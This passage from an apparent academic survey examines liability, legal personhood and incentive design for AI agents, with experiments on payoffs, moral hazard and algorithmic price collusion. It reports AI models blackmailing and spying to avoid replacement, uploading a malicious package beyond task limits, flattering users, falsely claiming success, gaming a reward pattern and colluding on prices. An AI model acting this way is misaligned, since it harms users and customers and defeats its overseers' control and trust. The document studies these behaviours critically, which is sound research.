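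They applied this to a simulated car that hit a pedestrian on a slippery road, at a crossing partly hidden by a parked truck. They required a quotient of at least 0.75 and an average scope of at least 0.5 to count a result as evidence of intention. The original accident gave 0.73 and 0.18, so they drew no conclusion. They then varied the road surface and the pedestrian's caution, and in some versions removed the truck. Across 21 scenarios the averages were 0.84 and 0.50, just enough to count as evidence that the car had meant to hit the pedestrian. Another driving program scored 0.14. A third was still around 0.53 after 100 scenarios, which was inconclusive.

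The quotient does not depend on what the agent believed. A car with a broken camera would drive on as if the road were clear, whether or not the truck was there, and could score as high as a car that was trying to hit someone. Cano Córdoba and colleagues recognise this problem and say they can offer only incomplete evidence of intention. The method also requires an accurate model of everything relevant. Their model had about 120,000 states for one car and one pedestrian, and it is hard to see how anyone could write a comparable one for an agent negotiating a licence. Even so, in *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) recommends the measure for working out responsibility after an autonomous system has caused unintended harm.

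### Legal duties without rights

A human agent must obey the law, but treating a machine's conduct as intentional does not put the machine under the same duty. Under American agency law, a human agent need only follow lawful instructions, and she is personally liable for wrongs she commits on her principal's orders. An employee whose manager tells him to forge an invoice must therefore refuse.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that this will create a market for "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and obey the law only when breaking it would do the user more harm than good. They compare such an agent to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. An AI henchman could be a better accomplice than a person because it would have no selfish reason to testify in return for a lighter sentence, its memory might be erasable, and it could hide its crimes from its user so the user could plausibly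 deny knowing about them.

Making users pay for the harm would discourage some of this, but not when the AI henchman expects to escape detection, and often not when the user has legal immunity. In one of O'Keefe and colleagues' scenarios, a president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival, and they hack the rival's campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders.

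They propose making AI agents "legal actors", their term for entities that the law regards as capable of their own actions and subject to duties. Legal actors would not need rights. The law already separates rights from duties when it protects the interests of children and future generations but imposes fewer duties on them than on competent adults, or none. They answer the objection that tools cannot have duties by comparing an ordinary knife, which can't detect that someone is about to commit murder with it, to one that could detect this and retract its blade. They argue that it would be reasonable to require the second knife to do so.

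Many legal duties depend on a state of mind, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to establish one. A court might presume that an agent knows whatever is in its input, and infer its intent from its instructions, its training or the reasoning it writes before acting. Rauba and colleagues pointed out that a model's explanation may be a later rationalisation, so the written reasoning needs particular caution. Lawmakers could instead drop the mental element. An agent would then break a rule against deceptive business practices if it made a false statement that a reasonable person with the same information would have expected to cause harm.

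Most of the enforcement would fall on developers and users, who would have to ensure that their agents obeyed the law and, in settings such as government, demonstrate this before putting them to work. The proposal avoids Kolt's doubts about incentives because it does not require the machine to mind being punished. In practice the machine's duty would work much like a design standard for the people who make it. Its advantage over an ordinary safety standard is that a requirement to obey the criminal law covers acts that no regulator thought to list. Language models can read the laws themselves, whereas earlier scholars assumed that engineers would have to translate each law into code.

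O'Keefe and colleagues would let agents take some legal risks rather than require perfect obedience to every law. They are unsure how far the requirement to obey the law should extend beyond high-stakes uses such as government.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues agree that people should answer for much of what machines do, but do not think this is enough. The person behind a machine may be abroad, dead, insolvent or impossible to find, and even a careful and solvent user cannot foresee or supervise every decision it makes. They imagine a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. It may make sense to hold Walmart liable, but it would be perverse if the law could never punish the employee, who could have prevented the crime by not committing it.

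To penalise a machine, a court has to know which one to penalise. One article opens with a scenario in which a user lets Claude improve her home internet connection. Claude launches seventeen copies of itself, which work with other companies' models and an outside mapping service. One of these programs approves a connection through a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI calls, some of the programs no longer exist, and no one claims the one that gave the approval.

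"Thin" identity would connect each act to a human principal, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity would sort the programs into lasting units, each with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects whatever made the decision.

Arbel and colleagues use a pair of identical twins to explain the difficulty. Betty misbehaves, but Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change what Betty does. If the twins are happy when either gets what she wants, Anna will confess while Betty keeps misbehaving. To deter them, the law would have to treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

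The boundaries between machine agents must likewise depend on their goals, which can't be inferred from a name or version number. Copies of one model may share a goal or compete, and models from different companies may work as a unit. A long-running agent's model, instructions and memory may also be replaced one by one.

Arbel and colleagues propose an alternative to reading these goals directly, an "algorithmic corporation" (A-corp) that people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Software would act for it using a cryptographic key, and whoever held the main key could issue limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100. Any act carrying a valid key would count as the company's own, so the company could not argue that a subordinate program had exceeded its authority. A public record of owners would supply thin identity.

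They expect thick identity to develop without anyone designing it. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue any goal. If it shared full control with a program that had different goals, that program could spend the company's money or make the company liable for damages. The system would therefore share control only with programs it trusted to share its goals, and companies whose systems judged badly would run out of money and disappear.

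This assumes that the machine treats the company's money as a means to its own goals and plans far enough ahead to protect it. It is also open to Oliver's objection, because managers who guard a company's money for their own purposes have a conflict of interest with its owner. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner whose goals differed from the machine's might take all the money out as dividends. Little would then be left for the machine to protect or the cyclist to collect.

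### When the machine cannot pay

The size of the company's assets matters even if the machine responds perfectly to incentives. Suppose a company run by software has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss of 1,000,000, and a precaution costing 1,000 a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. The precaution prevents an average loss of 5,000 a year, so it is well worth taking.

A company that can pay only up to its assets, A, sees less of that benefit. The precaution reduces its expected payments by 0.005 × A, so it takes the precaution only if

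0.005 × A ≥ 1,000, or A ≥ 200,000.

(If the 1,000 comes out of the same assets, the threshold is 199,000.) An actor whose assets can't cover the damages it might owe is called judgment-proof.

| Company's assets | What the precaution saves the company each year | Does it take the precaution? | Average yearly loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 250 | No | 9,500 |
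| 200,000 | 1,000 | Yes, just | 4,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | Yes | 0 |

At 200,000 the company behaves as carefully as it should, but a victim who loses 1,000,000 still recovers only a fifth of it.

The same arithmetic applies to people, but machines make it easier to exploit. Suppose an owner with 1,000,000 runs twenty such agents. If a single company runs them all and takes the precaution for each, the expected cost of precautions and damages is about 115,000 a year. If she puts each agent in its own company with 50,000, and those companies skip the precaution, her expected cost falls to 10,000. Arbel and colleagues reply that the cost of registering and funding each company would discourage this, and that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital.

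A legislature could require a minimum level of capital. A minimum of 200,000 would be enough to ensure that the precaution is taken, which has a net benefit of 4,000 a year. As a deterrent, the requirement is therefore worthwhile only if tying up the money costs less than 2% a year. Full compensation would require five times as much capital.

Insurance pools the risk, so nobody has to set aside the whole sum. An insurer covering the full loss would have to charge at least 10,000 a year without the precaution and 5,000 with it, which gives the company good reason to spend the 1,000. This works only if the insurer can check that the company has taken the precaution. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and the insurance creates moral hazard. The law would also have to make cover compulsory, because an uninsured company with assets of 50,000 expects to pay only 500 a year in damages.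 Gervais and Nay suggest mandatory insurance or a shared compensation fund. A fund would pay victims, but it would not encourage care unless safer companies contributed less.

The law could instead make the owner pay. If she has 1,000,000 and is liable for the whole loss, the precaution saves her 5,000, no matter how little the company owns. Arbel and colleagues object that such liability deters nothing when the owner had no practical way to prevent the harm. Liability would not change her precautions in that case, but it could still affect which machine she chose and whether she used one at all.

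### Legal personhood and the people behind the machine

The A-corp would make the company a legal person, not the AI model. The practical argument for this is that the victim would have a named defendant that owns property and still exists after the programs that caused the harm are gone. Corporations have worked this way for centuries, although they too began as legal fictions that scandalised some jurists. Gervais and Nay note that several American states already allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested going further by giving the most sophisticated robots their own legal status as "electronic persons".

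Gervais and Nay think personhood for machines is unnecessary and probably harmful. Existing rules can already trace a machine's acts to the people behind it, and its developer or deployer would pay the damages in any case. A machine cannot feel shame, and it may be able to escape a penalty by changing form. They point out that the law makes the keepers of dangerous animals pay for the harm those animals do, without asking what the animal intended. Machines should be easier to handle this way because somebody designed them.

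The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki would ban businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would mostly be useful for crime. Thomas Buocz and Iris Eisenberger are more neutral. They argue that legal personhood is only a bundle of rules, so the useful debate is about which rules to include.

The most serious objection to making machines liable is that people will use them to avoid their own liability, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers and users are creating and directing a new kind of actor, and that recognising machines as actors describes this more accurately. They add that developers and users should have to ensure that the machines obey the law. This is a good answer for their own proposal, which leaves human liability in place.

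Arbel and colleagues' proposal is harder to defend, because it would normally limit the owner's liability to her stake in the company, partly to encourage people to use the A-corp. She would still be liable for her own negligence and for any wrong she ordered, and they would accept wider liability if it proved necessary in practice. In the example above, victims lose nothing if the company's liability is added to that of a solvent owner, but if it replaces the owner's, a company with 50,000 skips the precaution and victims bear 95% of the loss. Under the A-corp's default rule, a cyclist with a claim for 1,000,000 could collect at most 50,000 from such a company, and nothing from its owner unless he could show that she was personally at fault or had misused the corporate form.

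## Do machine agents have interests that incentives can reach?

The limited funds of an algorithmic corporation would make its software careful only if the software acted to protect the money. For that, the machine must pursue some end that its principal did not set, and rewards or penalties connected with that end must change what it does. A machine could have either property without the other. A driverless car that subtracts expected damages when choosing an action responds to penalties but has no end of its own, while a system that resisted shutdown might not respond to money. Researchers have run more experiments on incentives than on ends, and the results depend heavily on the kind of incentive used.

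### Promises of pay

The simplest incentive to offer a language model is money. Experimental economists measure human effort with dull tasks, such as counting the zeros in a table, because pay strongly affects how hard people work on them. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) gave eight of these tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with 20 attempts at each. The models got 68.5% right on average with neutral instructions, 68.1% when the prompt said there was no pay, and 68.6% when it promised 50 cents for each correct answer. Telling the models that they were human participants made no difference either. The effects on individual models and tasks were mostly small and went in both directions, so there does not seem to be a group of models that responded to the money.

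Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* that neither tips nor threats had a meaningful effect on performance on difficult academic benchmarks. Wording could dramatically change performance on a single question, but nobody could predict which questions would benefit.

Belotti and colleagues conclude that language models have no effort to adjust, because each query triggers a fixed computation. This seems too strong, since many current models write out their reasoning before they answer and can vary how much they write. Sreenivas and Larson treated the amount of reasoning as the contractor's hidden effort. Belotti and colleagues capped each response at 2,048 tokens and set the models with adjustable effort to high, which left little room for an incentive to increase it. Their prompts also told every model to be as accurate as possible. A person given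 those instructions may still hold back some effort, and pay can change how much. The experiment is good evidence that a promise of money adds nothing to an instruction the model is already following, but it didn't require the models to give anything up.

The promised money was also imaginary. In *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives*, an earlier experiment, Johnson and Obradovich (2022) tried to create real stakes for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time. Johnson told the model that if it wrote "B", he would buy a certain number of tokens from OpenAI. If it wrote "A", he would buy anywhere between none and three times as many, so "A" meant trusting him. He used his own money, but it went to OpenAI. It is hard to see how the purchase could have made the model itself better or worse off, whereas a firm's employees can at least hope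 that its revenue will reach their salaries.

### Conflicts and contracts

Researchers can learn more by making a model give up one thing for another. Phelps and Ranson (2023), in *Of Models and Tin Men*, made an early attempt at this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model worked as a shopping assistant with instructions to act in the customer's best interests. In half of the 960 trials, the prompt also described the model as representing Shell Oil, believing in fossil fuels and being deeply committed to Shell's profits. The customer wanted an electric car if possible, and the shop offered a Tesla for $40,000 and a petrol Porsche for $50,000.

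Phelps and Ranson also varied who would see the assistant's explanation. GPT-4 nearly always bought the Porsche. GPT-3.5 bought it in about 60% to 80% of usable trials when Shell would see the explanation, but in fewer than 10% when Shell wouldn't. In the other half of the trials, the assistant followed OpenAI's ethical guidelines, and the customer preferred a Nazi propaganda film to a romantic comedy. Both models always chose the comedy.

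Phelps and Ranson take the GPT-3.5 result as a sign that transparency rules could influence machine agents as they influence people. The result is suggestive, but the conflict came from the prompt, which gave the assistant two principals with opposing wishes and no evident stake of its own. Phelps and Ranson intended Shell's values to represent the values a developer instils in training. The comparison is reasonable, but a sentence in a prompt may be much easier to override than months of training. Both models are also long out of date.

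Kirshner, Pan and Wu (2025) came closer to the standard theory of contracts in *The AI agent's dilemma*, where language models played both sides of a hidden-effort game. The model acting as principal chose between an incentive contract, a trust contract and a bonus contract, and the model acting as agent then chose how much costly effort to supply. Malenfant (2026) reports in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* that the models favoured enforceable incentives over trust, and that more deliberation moved them closer to the theoretical equilibrium.

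A contract based on trust, like the fixed wage in the goldmine example, gives a selfish agent no reason to work, so the models' choices fit the theory. However, a model could make the same choices because it had learned the theory from economics textbooks, even if it didn't care about the payoffs.

Results from other games also suggest that models which reason more behave more like the agents in textbooks. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found that GPT-4o cooperated excessively and responded little to incentives, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, came closer to maximising its payoff. They propose further training to give models the preferences a designer wants. If that works, developers can choose how sensitive a model is to incentives, and results from one model may not generalise to the next.

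### Costly help for a teammate

Malenfant's experiment is the most precise test of whether stated payoffs influence current models. It uses Holmström's 1982 theory of moral hazard in teams, in which each member bears the whole burden of her effort but receives only part of what it produces, so members do too little even when everyone would be better off if they all did more.

In the game, two agents each choose from a list of options, one of which is unsafe. Neither can see which of its own options is unsafe. Each can either answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35 or look up the other agent's unsafe option for a penalty of 0.10. An agent that looks it up can post a warning. A correct final choice earns 0.15, and each agent gets another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

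With everything else working as intended, each agent gets 0.55 if both help and 0.35 if neither does. If only one helps, the helper loses 0.10 and the other gets 0.50. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should therefore help only if it is at least 90% sure that the other will.

The need to guess what the partner will do makes the results hard to interpret, so Malenfant also ran a version with a scripted partner. There, help always led to team success and its absence always led to failure. Team success was worth 1 in total, and the model received a share α of it. Helping cost the model 0.35 in lost reward plus the lookup cost k, so it gained from helping only if

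α ≥ 0.35 + k.

With a lookup cost of 0.10, the break-even share is 45%. A model with a share of 30% would lose 0.15 by helping, although the team would gain much more than that. Malenfant varied the share and the cost and recorded 3,015 decisions from each of five models. Three of them followed the formula closely:

| Model | Helped when it would lose 0.05 | Helped at break-even | Helped when it would gain 0.05 |
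|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | Nearly 100% |

The other two, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, helped more than half the time at every combination of share and cost. Muse helped noticeably more often when its share was high, but Fable's rate hardly changed. Fable helped in 98% of the cases where helping reduced its own payoff. Misunderstanding the payoffs can't explain this, because all five models answered separate questions about them almost perfectly. In the reasons they gave, Fable and Opus sometimes acknowledged the loss and put their teammate's safety first.

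Opus helped in only 15% of cases just below break-even, but in 46% of all cases where helping lowered its own payoff. It apparently helped more often when it stood to lose more. This is puzzling because an agent with a fixed trade-off between its own payoff and the team's would help less often as its loss grew.

Fable was also inconsistent between the two versions of the game. It was more generous than Sol with a scripted partner but more selfish with a real one. With a real partner, Fable helped 56% of the time when the lookup was free and only 6% of the time when it cost 0.15. Sol helped 99% of the time at that cost and 70% of the time at 0.30. At any cost above 0.15, a selfish player should refuse even if its partner is certain to help, though both players would be better off if both helped until the cost reaches 0.30. Doubt about the partner could be the reason for Fable's refusals, since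 help from one side alone doesn't earn the team reward. Even so, an economist who estimated Fable's preferences from one version would have badly mispredicted its behaviour in the other.

Incompetence can easily look like shirking, as it does with the smaller models in the study. Gemma-2-2B looked up the unsafe option 78% of the time, but useful information reached its partner only 9% of the time. Mistral NeMo gave a valid response in 7% of cases. A principal who saw only that the team had failed might try a larger reward, which wouldn't help with either problem.

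### Incentive or instruction

The close fit to Malenfant's formula is strong evidence that some models can respond to payoffs almost exactly as the theory requires. It is less clear whether these payoffs are incentives in the usual sense. Sol received nothing for scoring 0.55 instead of 0.35. A miner who works for a bonus wants the money before his employer offers it, but Sol's objective came from the prompt, and Sol may have maximised it for the same reason that it would translate a letter on request.

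For many purposes this makes no difference, because a principal who controls the prompt can write a payoff into it and get the predicted behaviour. But that principal could usually just ask for the behaviour without a contract. Contracts are valuable because they work on agents who would otherwise do something else. If a payoff influences a model only because it is an instruction, it may have no effect once the model has stopped following instructions.

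Rewards can also work by changing the machine. Agarwal and colleagues used them this way in training, and Malenfant tried a milder form with GEPA, a method that lets a model repeatedly revise its own prompt in response to its score. The success rate of Muse's team rose from 22% to 100%, but this result is less impressive than it looks because the share of opportunities in which Muse looked up the unsafe option fell from 51% to 0.3%.

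Muse had found that the unsafe option in this version of the game always had the highest visible value, so each agent could pick the second highest. When Malenfant removed this pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero. With its original prompt, Muse still looked things up and succeeded 89% and 100% of the time in the same two conditions.

The reward had changed behaviour, but in a way that eliminated the effort it was meant to encourage. Holmström's theory suggests basing the reward on better evidence of effort. Malenfant did something similar with a second method, CREDIT, which reruns the same episode with and without the lookup and gives credit only if the lookup improved the result. The prompts that Muse developed under this method led to a lookup of the unsafe option every time, and the team succeeded in all three conditions. Employers can't test a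 human employee's effort this way because they can't rerun the same year without it.

### A chance to gain by lying

In the earlier audit example, an agent that cared only about its reward would claim success every time unless somebody checked. Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, set up a similar incentive in a simulated trading firm staffed entirely by copies of one open model, Llama-3.3-70B. Two traders took positions and reported them to a manager, who couldn't see what they had done.

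In one version, the traders' budgets depended on their true positions, so a false report gained them nothing. They misreported in 23 of 1,200 decisions. In the other version, the manager divided the capital between them based on their reports. This gave the traders a possible reason to lie, but they misreported in only 4 of 1,200 decisions.

These traders evidently did not behave like the agent in the audit example. Zhang and colleagues note that they did not establish that lying would have benefited the traders, and a trader that saw no advantage in lying had no reason to lie. The model may also have learned honesty in training, which would weaken the case for auditing every machine as though only the reward mattered to it. The study tested one fairly old model in one simulated firm, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

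A founder sent the manager instructions with different levels of competitive pressure, and the manager's behaviour changed. When the instructions attached consequences to the traders' performance, the average gap between the two traders' capital rose from 0.55 to 0.85, out of a total of 2. Much of the increase came from one level of pressure, and without that level the effect is barely distinguishable from chance. Explicit threats to take capital away appeared in only 0.3% of the manager's messages, so a founder who looked for pressure only in the messages could easily have missed the change in how the manager treated its staff.

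### Ends that the principal did not set

A machine can serve goals its user doesn't share even if it has none of its own. Phelps and Ranson point out that the developer trains a model before users have access to it. The training data that shaped GPT-3.5's values came from just 40 contractors, and millions of people with different values then used the model, so some conflict was inevitable. To the user, an assistant that refuses to rent a propaganda film is pursuing someone else's goal, though few people would object in this case.

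More worryingly, a model may pursue a goal that nobody chose. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such harmful behaviour by giving models considerable autonomy in simulated workplaces and then creating a conflict, for example by letting a model learn that it was about to be replaced. According to passages reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major developer they tested were at least sometimes willing to do serious harm, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. Lynch and colleagues attributed these acts to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion. At the time, they knew of no such case outside experiments.

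Rauba and colleagues cite this study as evidence that language-model agents acquire goals such as self-preservation. They report that the behaviour was avoidable only when the model faced neither a conflict of goals nor a threat to itself. A model that harms the company because the company has changed direction may be pursuing the goal it originally received, as an overzealous employee might, whereas one that does harm merely because it faces replacement seems to have a stake in its own survival. Even then, survival might matter to the model only because it can't finish its task once it has been replaced.

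Anthropic's more recent documents describe similar tests. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a report on the models' tested behaviour, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 roughly comparable to the earlier Opus 4.8 on alignment. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model showed less risky behaviour on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6, but that Anthropic's more capable recent models did better still on alignment overall. This ranking does not support the idea that more capable models are necessarily more self-interested. However, Anthropic was assessing its own products, and a model can improve on such tests without anyone learning why it misbehaved before.

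Real incidents are more informative about motive. Anthropic investigated several cybersecurity incidents involving its models and identified two recurring problems. The models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the case that concerned Anthropic most, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software.

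Anthropic describes these models as going too far in pursuing a task, not as trying to save themselves. Their behaviour is closer to that of the robot with the vase than to that of a dishonest employee, so an incentive contract has little self-interest to act on. A bonus for finishing the task would presumably make such behaviour worse.

### Real goals or imitation

Whether the workplace experiments reveal real goals is disputed. One objection is that the scenarios are contrived, because the model learns of an imminent threat and finds a way to stop it at the same time, which practically suggests the harmful act. Few real deployments combine the two. The usual reply is that developers have to test rare situations deliberately, because a system with a billion users will eventually encounter them. That justifies running the tests, but their results are still not a good estimate of how often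 the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

The model may also recognise the fiction and play along, like an actor who threatens someone on stage without wishing to hurt him. This explanation was fairly reassuring before the cybersecurity incidents, but it is less so now that Anthropic has found models discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. A model that treats a live system as fictional can cause damage without any hostile goal.

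A related explanation is imitation. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of employees who fight dismissal and computers that refuse to be switched off. A model might threaten an executive because such stories tend to continue that way. Lynch and colleagues found the behaviour in models from many developers. Imitation would produce this result, because those developers train their models on much of the same writing, but so would a general tendency for capable agents to protect themselves.

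Perhaps the hardest objection for an economist is that a machine agent's preferences may not be stable enough to count as interests. Fable's generosity depended on which version of the game it was playing, and Meincke and colleagues saw large swings from small changes in wording. A contract designed for one set of preferences is useless if a new prompt brings out another. People's choices also vary with how the options are described, yet economists still find it useful to say that people have interests, so some inconsistency is tolerable. Sol's behaviour with a scripted partner was more regular than most people's would be. But that regularity concerned a payoff the experimenter had assigned, and the agents in Gervais and Nay's experiment persisted with a goal that came from the user, so neither result is evidence that a machine had a goal of its own.

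To separate an interest from imitation, researchers need a situation in which the two explanations predict different behaviour. Malenfant did this for a simpler question. Muse's perfect score could have come from careful lookups or a lucky pattern, and he distinguished them by breaking the pattern while keeping the prompt fixed. A similar test for self-preservation could keep the threat to the model but change the story around it to one in which a human character would leave willingly, such as a planned retirement. A model that is only following a familiar plot should then stop resisting, while one with an interest in continuing to run should still resist. It should resist even when its replacement would do the same task equally well and the task therefore gives it no reason to stay.

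An agent with an interest should also be willing to trade other things for it at a fairly stable rate. Malenfant could say roughly how large a share Sol needed before it would help. If a model gave up about the same amount of task success to avoid replacement in a legal office, a hospital and a plain description with no story, imitation would be an unlikely explanation. If that amount varied wildly or fell to nothing when the wording changed, a contract would have little to offer the model. Even a consistent result would need support from ordinary deployments, because a model that recognised the test might behave differently in real use.

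A principal has to guard against blackmail before knowing whether the model has a real interest in survival or is imitating a thriller, because the harm to the blackmailed executive is the same. The answer would mainly affect the choice of remedy. An agent with a real interest in survival might accept a bargain, such as a promise to preserve it after replacement, but it might also look for another way to survive whenever the principal blocked one. An imitator would have no use for the bargain. Different training or even a different prompt might stop its behaviour, although the behaviour could return in a new situation that resembled the old story. In both cases, the principal would be protected by restricting what the agent can reach and checking what it does as well as what it writes.

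## How machine misbehaviour differs from human misbehaviour

Principal-agent theory mostly deals with misbehaviour that has a motive, such as an insurance clerk napping at her desk because she prefers rest to work. Many machine failures look more like a clerk sending a payment to the wrong person, which needs no motive, and a bonus would not prevent them. Whether a model really wants to survive therefore matters for only some of the harm that machine agents do.

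### Familiar wrongs and their machine counterparts

The table pairs five familiar human wrongs with the nearest thing that a machine agent does.

| Human wrong | Nearest machine form | Cause of the machine form | Evidence it leaves | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirking to save effort | Stopping early or taking a shortcut | A limit on computing, or training that rewarded the shortcut | Low token counts and missing steps in the log | Change the limit or the reward, and test the result |
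| Self-dealing for private gain | Favouring the provider's products or goals | The provider's interest, which reaches the machine through training or instructions | A pattern across many choices, seldom visible in one | Compare rival systems and pursue the provider |
| False reporting to hide bad work | Claiming success after failure | Rewards for reports that nobody checked, or simple error | A log that contradicts the report | Check the work, not the report |
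| Collusion with competitors | Keeping prices high in parallel | Programs that learn to expect retaliation for price cuts | A price history, often without any messages | Test how the programs price against each other |
| Exceeding authority | Using any access that helps with the task | A goal without limits, and access wider than the task needs | A record of each action | Narrow the access |

Shirking and self-dealing depend on the agent's own interests. If a manager steers contracts to a relative, an investigator can trace the money to a bank account. A machine agent usually has no bank account, and the experiments described earlier found little sign that promises of pay make it try harder. When a machine does poor work, someone else, such as a provider that secretly ran a cheaper model, usually keeps the savings.

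A machine can make a false report without lying, because lying requires knowing the truth. In the audit example, rewarding reports of success without checking them tended to produce false reports, whether or not the machine knew they were false. A dishonest employee also has a reason to destroy the evidence, whereas a coding agent that falsely claims to have run a test will often leave a log with no record of it. Its principal can then catch the error by reading the log or running the test.

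An agent can exceed its authority without any private interest. In the software-repository incident described earlier, Mythos 5 was narrowly pursuing its task, whereas a salesman who promises a discount he can't authorise usually knows the limit and wants the commission. Restricting access as a remedy has fewer drawbacks for machines than for people. An employee who needs permission to open every door may resent it and leave, but a machine's principal loses only some speed and the tasks that needed the access.

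### Targets that miss the purpose

Employees often focus on the measure that determines their pay. A teacher whose bonus depends on test scores may drill her pupils on old papers, even though she knows they learn less that way. A machine can also favour a measure over the goal it stands for, but without gaining anything from doing so.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, praising bad ideas and encouraging their anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened another signal that limited flattery. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so training on approval can teach a model to agree with users.

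Such failures are hard to detect because the model scores well on the chosen measure. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. A larger reward for approval would have made the flattery worse. The remedy is to judge the model by something its training didn't reward, and in this case the testers' concerns were more accurate than the tests and the trial.

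### High prices without an agreement

A pricing program can serve its principal well and still harm his customers. In an ordinary cartel, competitors agree to keep prices up, and they often leave messages or witnesses behind. Software can reach a similar result without an agreement, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They had programs set prices for rival sellers using Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of each one's payoff. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished price cuts with a period of low prices, then gradually returned to high ones.

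Q-learning needs long and costly training, so it was unclear whether firms would use it for this purpose. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested language models, which don't need that extra training. Two agents built on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself. Each was instructed to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or price wars, or reveal that the competitor was a machine.

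The demand formula in this experiment shows why high prices can last. Each unit costs 1 to make. If each seller picks the price that is best for itself given the other's price, both charge about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The profits per period are as follows:

| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
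| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| A cuts to 1.66 while B stays at 1.92 | 41.2 | About 20 |

Seller A gains 7.5 by cutting its price for one period. If both sellers then charge the competitive price for just one period before returning to 1.92, A loses 11.4. The cut is worthwhile only if A values the next period's profit at less than about two-thirds of this period's. Neither seller has to promise anything, as long as each expects the other to retaliate.

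Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices were above the competitive level with both. When the instructions repeated that profit was the goal, the two firms together earned close to what a monopolist would. Prices were lower with the other set, which included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. A regulator reading either set would find no apparent instruction to collude.

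The agents' notes offered a partial explanation. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. So few mentions would be weak evidence on their own, but Fish and colleagues also returned to early points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a warning against price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The main result held for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

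Research on German petrol stations, cited in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), adds evidence from a real market. In places with just two competitors, margins rose once both had pricing software, but not while only one had it.

High prices may be less stable when the agents differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that an impatient agent has more reason to undercut. In the example above, an agent that valued each period's profit at less than about 40% of the previous period's would cut its price even if the retaliation never ended. But Fish and colleagues found high prices even when the firms used different kinds of pricing agent, so it is unclear how far variety among agents would protect customers.

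Competition law is hard to apply to such cases because it generally requires an agreement. The American prosecutor Daniel Glad said in May 2026 that algorithmic collusion could be prosecuted under criminal law, but Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code* (2026) notes that prosecutors must still prove beyond a reasonable doubt that competitors agreed. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, the firms make no agreement. Each firm separately tells its own program to maximise its profit, which is lawful. Human sellers may also lawfully follow each other's prices if each decides alone. That rule does less harm when sellers find it hard to keep prices high without communicating, but software may make it easier for them to do so.

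Some machine collusion does leave the traditional evidence, such as a written proposal to fix prices. In *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, models with an optional chat channel formed cartels without being told to. One model proposed that the sellers all ask for 63 and never undercut one another. If people had written that message, a court would recognise it as price-fixing. When models write it, the court would also have to decide whether the firms had agreed to anything, given that no human had intended to collude.

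Several current disputes are easier for the law to handle because competitors chose to use the same software, and a court may infer an understanding between them from that choice. Newsday reports that RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, settled a federal antitrust suit, and that 26 property companies agreed to pay $141 million in a class action over their use of the software. According to PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026), a proposed class action makes similar claims against petrol-station operators, including Walmart and BP.

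New York went further and banned algorithmic rent-setting tools starting in December 2025. RealPage sued, arguing that the ban restricted its freedom of speech, and a federal court has since blocked part of the law, as PYMNTS reported in *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026).

### One fault in many copies

Competitors who have never shared a pricing tool may still use the same language model. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) studies two sellers in this position. If the model is biased towards high prices, the bias affects both sellers.

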